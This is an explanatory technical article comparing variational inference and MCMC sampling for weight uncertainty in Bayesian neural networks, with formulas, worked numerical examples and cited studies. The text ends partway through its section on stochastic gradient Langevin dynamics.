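# Sampling versus Variational Inference for Uncertainty in Neural Network Weights

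## What is uncertainty about the weights, and how is it measured?

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a number to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers in the matrices, and usually the added numbers too, are called weights. A toy network has about a hundred weights and a large one has billions. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight.

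Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training examples about as well. These settings mostly give the same answers on inputs that resemble the training data, but their answers can differ widely on other inputs, and a single trained network does not show this. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over all the settings. Jospin, Laga and colleagues explain in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that this is useful in practice because one can draw several networks from the distribution and compare their predictions. The more the predictions disagree, the higher the uncertainty.

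### From prior to prediction

Let $w$ stand for the full list of weights and $D$ for the training data, which consist of $N$ inputs $x_n$ with their correct outputs $y_n$. The prior, $p(w)$, expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, $p(D|w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the correct outputs:

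$$p(D|w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n|x_n, w)$$

For a classifier, $p(y|x,w)$ is simply the network's output for class $y$. For regression, where the output is a number, it is normally a Gaussian around the network's output, and the width of that Gaussian stands for the noise in the measurements. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D|w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

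Relative to the prior, the posterior gives more probability to weight settings that fit the data well and less to those that fit it badly. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that with a Gaussian prior, the most probable setting is the one that training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) looks for. A network trained this way therefore ends up near one peak of the posterior, while the Bayesian treatment also includes the settings around that peak and any other peaks.

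To predict the output for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution, or Bayesian model average:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y|x,w_m)$$

In practice, people compute the sum on the right using $M$ networks $w_1, \dots, w_M$ drawn from the posterior. It averages the networks' predictions rather than their weights, because two good networks can have very different weights, and a network with the averaged weights may be useless.

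Drawing those networks is hard because neither integral has a closed form. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the logarithm of likelihood times prior is a quadratic function of the weights, so the posterior is also Gaussian and its mean and spread follow from a formula. In a network, each layer's weights multiply outputs of the previous layer that have passed through a non-linear function, so the logarithm is no longer quadratic in the weights. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight has $10^{151}$ points, and each point needs a pass over the training data. Modern networks have millions of weights and their posteriors have many separate peaks, as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues describe in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really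 Like?* (2021).

The posterior over the weights must be approximated. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples networks using a random walk that visits regions of weight space in proportion to their posterior probability. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, such as independent Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior.

Both lines of work go back to the early 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay used a Gaussian approximation to the posterior to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. He argued in a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), that a classifier's output should come from averaging over the posterior. In the same year, Neal showed in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* that a sampler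 could approximate the predictive distribution arbitrarily closely, which a Gaussian cannot do. Neal developed the method further in the thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), and it is now better known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Each step uses the whole data set, which became a burden as data sets grew. Gillis and Trappenberg, in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), date the first practical large-scale versions of both lines to 2011, when Graves published a variational scheme for networks and Welling and Teh published stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that computes each step from a small batch of data. Four years later, Blundell and colleagues removed a bias from Graves's gradients and made the variational scheme work with non-Gaussian priors.

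### Ignorance and noise

A predictive distribution can be spread out because the data are noisy or because there were too few data to determine the weights. Uncertainty from noise is called aleatoric, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. Uncertainty about the weights is called epistemic, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The distinction matters when deciding whether to collect more data or whether to trust a prediction far from the training set.

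The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over $C$ classes it is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a certain outcome has zero. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the entropy of the predictive distribution as follows:

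$$\underbrace{H[p(y|x,D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w|D)}\,H[p(y|x,w)]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I(y;w\,|\,x,D)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the weights by seeing the true output. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the expected entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

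If there are two classes, A and B, and three sampled networks give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.693 nats. The individual entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, with a mean of 0.448. The mutual information is the difference, 0.245 nats, which is above zero because the networks' predictions differ. If all three networks instead give 0.5, the average prediction and total entropy stay the same, but the mean of the individual entropies rises to 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.

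| Probabilities of class A | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.013 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In regression, a similar split uses the variance. If each of $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ (aleatoric) plus the variance of the $\mu_m$ (epistemic). Three networks that predict 1, 2 and 3, each with noise variance 0.5, have an aleatoric variance of 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.67.

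Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is useful by letting an algorithm choose which inputs to label next. One version chose the inputs with the highest mutual information, and the other chose those with the highest total entropy. After 150 rounds, the mutual-information version had the better log-likelihood on held-out data where the noise level varied with the input (−1.79 against −1.92; higher is better) and on a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). The two performed about equally on a third problem, where epistemic and total uncertainty rose and fell together. They also found that the split depends on the posterior approximation. Their preferred approximation gave a decomposition similar to HMC's, but variational Bayes did not.

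These numbers have limitations. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and which inputs it receives. They also report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when networks differ but none is confident. In the middle row of the table, for example, the three networks disagree about which class is more likely, yet the mutual information is close to zero.

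### Scores on held-out data

Most comparisons of approximate methods score predictions on test data kept out of training. The standard score is the test log-likelihood (TLL), the average log probability that the predictive distribution gives to the correct answers on $n$ test points:

$$\text{TLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i|x_i, D)$$

Giving the correct answer probability 0.9 contributes −0.105 to the test log-likelihood, while giving it probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a few confident mistakes can lower the score sharply. The score is also an estimate from a finite test set. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) recommends putting an interval of two standard errors around it and regarding one method as better only if the intervals do not overlap.

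Calibration asks a narrower question, namely whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

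ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a low ECE does not guarantee good predictions. For example, a model that assigns 50% to each class for every input has an ECE of about zero on a test set with two equally common classes.

Regression studies usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the average prediction and the empirical coverage, which is the share of test values that fall inside the model's 95% interval. This share should be about 95%. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the samples as the ends of the 95% interval.

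### A good score does not show a good posterior

A higher test log-likelihood is not reliable evidence that a method has come closer to the true posterior, though many papers have treated it that way. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) gives a small counterexample, in which a network with 50 hidden units was fitted to 80 points from a cubic curve, with no data between −1 and 1. A long HMC run, which served as the ground truth, gave a predictive band that widened across the gap, as it should when no data constrain the curve there. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate method that needs less computation, gave the same average prediction with a far narrower band. On test points spread evenly from −4 to 4, its log-likelihood was −0.25, compared with −0.42 for HMC. The network was more flexible than a cubic curve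 needs, so the correct posterior was wide in the gap. The true curve happened to lie within the narrow band, so underestimating the uncertainty improved the score.

An approximation that overstates uncertainty can also score a higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grew with the input, using a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then took a very accurate approximation and inflated its variance in stages. The test log-likelihood rose as the approximation got worse. The highest-scoring version put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, too wide a range to conclude that the input matters. Some inflated approximations also outscored the exact posterior when the model had the correct form and was fitted to ten data points.

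Up to a constant, the test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats). This comparison does not involve the posterior. With limited data or an imperfect model, the exact posterior's own predictions differ from the truth, so an approximation can move closer to the truth while moving away from the posterior. The posterior's predictions would match the truth given unlimited data and a correct model, but Deshpande and colleagues reply that essentially every real model is wrong somewhere, and that anyone with no uncertainty left has little reason to be Bayesian. According to Yao and colleagues, RMSE and coverage have the same weakness, though they found the usual scores a reasonable but imperfect guide on a second problem, where the network's flexibility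 suited the data.

None of this makes the score a bad one for someone who only wants predictions, and Deshpande and colleagues say as much. It does mean that a claim about inference needs a comparison with the posterior itself, or with the best available stand-in. Izmailov and colleagues built such a stand-in with HMC on image and text classifiers, and compared the predictions $p$ of cheaper methods with its predictions $\hat{p}$ in two ways. Agreement is the share of test points on which both give the highest probability to the same class:

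$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{c}_i = c_i\}}{n}$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the reference's top class for test point $i$, $c_i$ is the cheaper method's, and the numerator counts the points where the two match. The total variation distance compares the probabilities themselves, and lower is better:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \bigl|\hat{p}(y=j|x_i) - p(y=j|x_i)\bigr|$$

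If the reference gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the method being tested gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the two agree on the top class, but their total variation distance is 0.35. The distance is therefore more informative than agreement for judging uncertainty estimates. Both measures compare only predictions, so a method could score well even if its distribution over weights were rather different from the reference's. Their reliability also depends on the reference, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no check can guarantee that an MCMC run has reached the true posterior, since there may always be regions it never sampled.

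## How does mean-field variational inference approximate the posterior?

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. This turns inference into optimisation, so it can use the same gradient descent and software as ordinary training. The difficulty is measuring the distance from $q$ to a posterior that nobody can compute.

### An objective without the unknown constant

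The usual measure is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior:

$$\text{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w|D)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w|D)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over weight settings drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule gives $\log p(w|D) = \log p(D|w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$, and substituting this produces

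$$\text{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w|D)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(D|w) - \log p(w)] + \log p(D)$$

The troublesome quantity is $p(D)$, the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which statisticians call the evidence. It is a single number that does not depend on $q$. Whichever $q$ minimises the first part of the right-hand side therefore also minimises the whole, and the evidence never has to be computed. The first part with its sign reversed is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

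$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)]}_{\text{fit to the data}} - \underbrace{\text{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{distance from the prior}}$$

The ELBO equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Because that divergence is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, the log evidence. It can also be written as the expected log-likelihood, which is higher when networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data, minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. Blundell and colleagues minimize the negative of the ELBO and call its two terms the likelihood cost and the complexity cost.

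Suppose a model has one weight that can only be 0 or 1. The prior gives each value probability 0.5, and the data have probability 0.2 if the weight is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1. The evidence is 0.4, its logarithm is −0.916, and the posterior probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. A $q$ that gives each value probability 0.5 has an expected log-likelihood of −1.060 and a KL divergence of zero from the prior, so its ELBO is −1.060. This is 0.144 nats below the log evidence, and the difference is the KL divergence from this $q$ to the posterior. Changing $q$ to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the ELBO to −0.916, equal to the log evidence.

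If $q$ could be any distribution at all, maximising the ELBO would return the exact posterior, a result that Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, credits to Zellner. The approximation comes entirely from restricting $q$. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) restricts it to an independent Gaussian for each weight:

$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j\,|\,\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

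The 151-weight network from the previous section then needs 302 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. A Gaussian that also recorded how the weights vary together would need 11,627, and for a network with 25 million weights it would need more than 300 trillion. Mean-field inference needs far fewer because $q$ leaves out all correlations between weights.

### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, maximises the ELBO by gradient descent. It splits the training data into $B$ minibatches, and each step goes as follows:

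1. For every weight, draw a noise value $\varepsilon_j$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$.
3. Run one minibatch through the network with these weights and backpropagate as usual, which gives the gradient $g_j$ of the minibatch's negative log-likelihood with respect to $w_j$.
4. Use $g_j$ as the data's gradient for the mean and $g_j \varepsilon_j$ as the data's gradient for the standard deviation. To each, add the gradient of the KL term multiplied by $1/B$.
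5. Move $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ a small step against their gradients.

Step 2 is the reparameterisation. The noise has a fixed distribution, and the adjustable parameters enter only through a sum and a product, so ordinary calculus gives the effect of each parameter on the loss. The resulting gradients are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over the noise. To keep the standard deviation positive, the algorithm stores an unrestricted number $\rho_j$ and computes $\sigma_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j})$.

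Take a weight with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If the noise comes out as −1.2, the network runs with $w = 0.18$. If the gradient there is 2, the mean gets a gradient of 2 and the standard deviation gets −2.4. The KL term has an exact formula when the prior is also a Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{KL}_j = \log\frac{s}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

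With $s = 1$, the example weight contributes $2.303 + 0.050 - 0.5 = 1.853$ nats to the KL divergence, almost all of it because the Gaussian is narrow.

| Mean | Standard deviation | KL from the prior, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.853 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 4.150 |

Blundell and colleagues estimated the KL term from the same sampled weights as the likelihood instead of using the formula. This performed neither better nor worse, and it let them use priors for which the KL term has no formula. The choice of prior mattered a good deal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 2.04% with a Gaussian prior, compared with 1.88% from ordinary training. A prior that mixed a wide and a very narrow Gaussian lowered the error to 1.32%, about the same as the 1.36% from dropout, a standard method that randomly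 switches off units during training.

They also tried spreading the KL term unevenly over the minibatches. Each minibatch carries half as much of it as the one before, so the first of ten carries about half of the total and the last about a thousandth. The shares still add up to one KL term per pass through the data.

To make a prediction, one averages the outputs of several networks drawn from the fitted $q$, which takes one pass per network. Running a single network with every weight at its mean is faster but loses much of the benefit for uncertainty. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with 272,000 weights. Averaging 64 sampled networks barely changed accuracy (92.7% against 92.5%) but cut the expected calibration error from 0.034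 to 0.008.

### Down-weighting the prior and starting from a trained network

The KL term sums over weights and the likelihood term sums over training examples, so the KL term can dominate when the weights far outnumber the examples. Suppose a network has a million weights, each with a KL of 1.85 nats like the one above, for a total of 1.85 million nats. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats per image, or 115,000 nats in all, so even a perfect fit could not reduce the loss by more than that. The best $q$ under the plain ELBO must therefore leave most weights close to the prior, where they add little to the KL term and contribute mainly noise. The network may then underfit badly.

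The usual remedy is to multiply the KL term by a factor $\beta$ well below 1. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (Marusic, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice and attributes it to the difficulty of choosing a sensible prior for a deep network. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weighted KL term in the example falls to 18,500 nats. This is equivalent to counting every training example 100 times, so the fitted distribution approximates a sharpened, or "cold", posterior and is narrower than an approximation to the true posterior would be.

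A different remedy keeps the KL term and improves the prior. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) does this for a model that predicts deaths in hospital from X-rays and patient records. Its prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions on corrupted inputs and on patients whose X-rays and records fit together poorly. In practice, this adds a third term to the objective. The model was better than the alternatives they tested at identifying cases to refer to a clinician.

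Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, drop the KL term altogether. They argue that $q$ need not collapse onto a single best network, even though noise in the weights normally hurts the fit. A network with more weights than examples has many directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. Spread along those directions does not affect the training loss, so gradient descent does not remove it. For linear models, they prove that training that starts at the prior ends at the distribution closest to the prior among all those that fit the data perfectly, with closeness measured by how far probability has to move (the 2-Wasserstein distance).

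This defence does not apply to a fully factorised $q$. The free directions usually involve several weights changing together, for instance one rising while another falls, and independent Gaussians cannot spread along such a direction without also spreading in others. In linear regression, shrinking the standard deviation of any weight that affects a training prediction lowers the expected loss of a factorised $q$, so without a KL term these standard deviations go to zero. Wenger and colleagues use correlated Gaussians in their experiments.

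Another common change is to start from a trained network. The means start at its weights and the standard deviations start small, so the optimiser mostly has to find how much noise each weight can tolerate. People also use this approach to apply the method to models that someone else has trained. Shen and colleagues, for example, started from a language model with 440 million weights trained with a standard optimiser. On very small data sets, they found it useful to count the examples more than once, which keeps $q$ narrow and stabilises a short training run. A drawback of starting from a trained network is that it largely determines which region of weight space $q$ will describe.

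### Getting the variances from curvature

Bayes by Backprop did not scale well. Shen and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work, including very noisy gradients. In the example, one draw gave a gradient of −2.4 for the weight's standard deviation, but most of that was the slope at the mean multiplied by random noise, which averages to zero. The part that remains after averaging depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves.

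Setting the average gradient for $\sigma_j$ to zero gives the best variance directly. If $h_j$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, averaged over $q$, then

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{N h_j + 1/s^2}$$

With 50,000 examples, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a curvature of 0.002, the approximate posterior's standard deviation for a weight is about 0.1. A weight with zero curvature keeps the prior's standard deviation, because the data do not constrain it. A method that tracks curvature during training can therefore compute the variances with little extra computation.

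Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), the optimiser Shen and colleagues introduced, works this way. It belongs to a line of methods based on natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution $q$ rather than the numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For example, moving a mean by 0.1 changes $q$ a lot if the standard deviation is 0.01 but very little if it is 1. Khan shows that for a factorised Gaussian, natural gradients lead to updates much like those of Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning.

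For each weight, IVON draws $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, computes the minibatch gradient $g$ of the average loss at $w$, and then updates four quantities:

$$\hat{h} = g\,\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

$$h \leftarrow (1-r)\,h + r\,\hat{h} + \frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{(h - \hat{h})^2}{h + \delta}$$

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,\frac{\bar{g} + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}$$

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}}$$

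Here $\bar{g}$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r$ is a very small number (0.00001 worked well), and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which takes the place of the prior. The number $\lambda$ is normally the size of the training set, and the last line then matches the formula for the best variance above. A larger $\lambda$ has the same effect as down-weighting the KL term.

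The first line estimates curvature by comparing gradients at randomly shifted weights. Suppose the gradient at the mean is 1, the curvature is 4 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. At $w = \mu + 0.1$ the gradient is 1.4 and the estimate is $1.4 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 14$. At $w = \mu - 0.1$ the gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is −6. The two estimates average to 4, the true curvature. Each estimate is poor on its own, so $r$ has to be small.

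Negative estimates are also a problem because they could make $h + \delta$ negative, which would make the variance meaningless. The last term in the update for $h$ prevents this. With $x = r(\hat{h} - h)/(h + \delta)$, the update multiplies $h + \delta$ by $1 + x + x^2/2$, which is always at least one half.

Adam, by contrast, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared minibatch gradients. These squares estimate curvature poorly for this purpose. In Shen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, using them gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for IVON's estimate. An earlier method that squares each example's gradient separately reached 92.4% but used 645 MB of memory instead of 363 MB.

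The starting value of $h$ sets the initial noise. On the same task, a starting value of 0.5 gave the best accuracy, 92.7%. That corresponds to an initial standard deviation of about 0.006 for $\lambda$ = 50,000, ignoring $\delta$. A starting value of 0.001 makes the noise more than twenty times larger, and the network finished at 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing. Very large starting values hurt calibration.

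IVON's reliability on small problems is less clear. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON broke down in 14 of 20 runs on an 83-weight network with 200 training points, even after an extensive search for good settings. The paper incorrectly describes IVON as using squared gradients, so it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the algorithm itself.

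Later work has mostly extended IVON or applied it to new problems. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise in IVON's updates by correcting each minibatch with information from an occasional pass over all or much of the data. This variant learned faster than IVON on simple convex problems. It also made better use of each gradient when training the language model GPT-2, but the extra passes cancelled any saving in running time. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts IVON to differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the result. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON's sampled weights to make a model try more varied behaviour in reinforcement learning.

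### Matching gradients instead of maximising the ELBO

Score-based variational inference changes the objective itself. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density with respect to the weights. For the posterior it is

$$\nabla_w \log p(w|D) = \nabla_w \log p(D|w) + \nabla_w \log p(w)$$

The evidence drops out here too, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Two distributions with the same score everywhere are the same distribution, so one can fit $q$ by matching its score to the posterior's. For one weight with a Gaussian $q$, the score is a straight line, $-(w - \mu)/\sigma^2$, which crosses zero at the mean and has slope $-1/\sigma^2$. If the posterior's score is 4 at $w = 0$ and 0 at $w = 1$, the matching Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 0.25.

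Earlier versions were impractical for large networks. Some required differentiating through the network twice, and others needed the exact score over the whole data set for each update, along with matrix operations that grow at least with the square of the number of weights. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, avoids both problems by moving $q$ in stages. From the current distribution $q_t$, the next one minimises

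$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_t}\Big[\alpha_t\,\|\nabla \log q(w) - \nabla \log q_t(w)\|^2 + \|\nabla \log q(w) - \nabla \log p(w|D)\|^2\Big]$$

The first part keeps the score of $q$ near the current score, and the second pulls it towards the posterior's score. The factor $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 towards 1 during training. If $q$ were flexible enough, each new score would be a weighted average of the current score and the posterior's. The posterior's score would get 80% of the weight at $\alpha_t = 0.25$ and 50% at $\alpha_t = 1$.

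The weights are sampled from the fixed $q_t$, so the algorithm does not have to differentiate through the sampling step. It computes the posterior's score once for each sampled network and reuses it for several updates of $q$. Minibatch noise does not bias the gradient, because the noisy score enters it linearly and the errors average out.

Kim proves that the procedure converges to the posterior, but only if each stage is solved exactly and the family of distributions can represent every weighted average of scores that arises. Kim concedes that ordinary families may not satisfy the second condition. That condition holds when both the posterior and $q$ are unrestricted Gaussians, but fails for a factorised $q$ whenever the posterior has correlations.

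Minimizing the KL divergence in the ELBO tends to fit only one mode of the posterior. Kim argues that score matching can address this, which is part of the motivation for using it. With a single Gaussian per weight, the gain must be limited, because one Gaussian cannot represent several separate peaks under any objective. The score-matching loss is also an average over samples from the current $q_t$, so a mode where $q_t$ has almost no probability contributes almost nothing to it.

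## How does stochastic gradient MCMC sample from the posterior?

Like score-based variational inference, a sampler uses the gradient of the log posterior. It repeatedly updates one network's weights, combining this gradient with random noise, and keeps some of the weight settings along the way as samples. Because it doesn't fit a distribution, nobody has to choose a family of distributions, and the samples can show non-Gaussian shapes and correlations between weights.

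### Langevin dynamics and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The simplest such rule is Langevin dynamics, which comes from physics:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\nabla \log p(w|D) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,z$$

The step size is $\epsilon$, and $z$ is a fresh Gaussian random number for each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gradient term alone is ordinary training with weight decay, which would end at a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps pushing the network away from that peak. The two terms balance because the gradient is multiplied by $\epsilon/2$ and the noise has variance $\epsilon$.

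If a single weight $w$ has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient of the log posterior is $-w$. Each step of size $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the weight by $1 - \epsilon/2$ and adds noise of variance $\epsilon$. The variance of the samples settles at $1/(1 - \epsilon/4)$. A step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 1.03, close to the true value, but a step size of 1 gives 1.33. The error arises because the sampler moves in discrete steps instead of continuously.

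The Metropolis-Hastings test, or accept-reject test, removes this error. It treats each step as a proposal and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the posterior densities at the new and old points, adjusted for how likely the sampler is to propose the move in each direction. The unknown evidence cancels in this ratio.

Langevin dynamics is slow because it is a random walk, which takes about a hundred times as many steps to get ten times as far. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the network momentum, so that it keeps moving the same way for many steps. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces the method to a 1987 physics paper by Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth. It defines a potential energy $U$ and a total energy $H$, where $r$ lists one momentum per weight:

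$$U(w) = -\log p(D|w) - \log p(w), \qquad H(w,r) = U(w) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j r_j^2$$

A common picture is a hockey puck sliding without friction over uneven ice, where $U$ is the height of the ice. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Take a half-step in momentum, $r \leftarrow r - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$.
3. Take a full step in position, $w \leftarrow w + \epsilon r$.
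4. Take another half-step in momentum, using the gradient at the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which together make one "leapfrog" step, as many times as planned.
6. Accept the final position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$. Otherwise stay at the old position and count it as a sample again.

Suppose $U = w^2/2$, the puck starts at $w = 1$ with momentum 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The starting energy is 0.625. One leapfrog step moves the puck to $w = 1.125$ with momentum −0.031, which raises the energy to 0.633, so the test accepts the move with probability 99%. Exact frictionless motion would conserve energy, so the test would accept every move, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains. A trajectory of a single leapfrog step is the same as one Langevin step of size $\epsilon^2$.

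Each leapfrog step needs a new gradient over the whole training set, and a good trajectory needs many steps. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a trajectory length (number of steps times step size) of $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a Gaussian with that standard deviation in every direction, this would be a quarter of an oscillation, after which the new position depends only on the random starting momentum. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes about 78,500 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training of an image classifier typically takes a few hundred. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's AI chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, and they present the result as a research tool rather than a practical method.

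### Minibatches and injected noise

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011), the Langevin rule uses a minibatch of $n$ examples in place of all $N$, and the step size $\epsilon_t$ shrinks over time:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p(w) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \log p(y_i|x_i,w)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon_t}\,z$$

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the log prior, which is $-w/s^2$ for a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The sum is the gradient of the log likelihood over the minibatch, and the factor $N/n$ scales it up to estimate the gradient over the whole data set. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, each example's gradient is multiplied by 500. The last term is the same injected noise as before.

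The minibatch gradient is right on average but noisy, so the update now contains a second source of randomness that the Langevin rule does not allow for. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-example gradients for a given weight, the scaled-up gradient has a noise variance of $V = N^2\sigma^2/n$. The update multiplies the gradient by $\epsilon/2$, so the minibatch noise enters with variance $(\epsilon/2)^2 V$, while the injected noise has variance $\epsilon$. Their ratio is

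$$\frac{(\epsilon/2)^2\,V}{\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon\,N^2\sigma^2}{4n}$$

The variance from minibatch noise shrinks with the square of the step size, while the variance of the injected noise shrinks in proportion to the step size, so minibatch noise becomes negligible relative to the injected noise as the steps get smaller. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a per-example gradient standard deviation of 0.01, the variance $V$ of the minibatch gradient estimate is 2,500, and the ratio of minibatch to injected variance is 625 times the step size.

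| Step size | Injected variance | Minibatch variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 6.25 |
| 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 1 |
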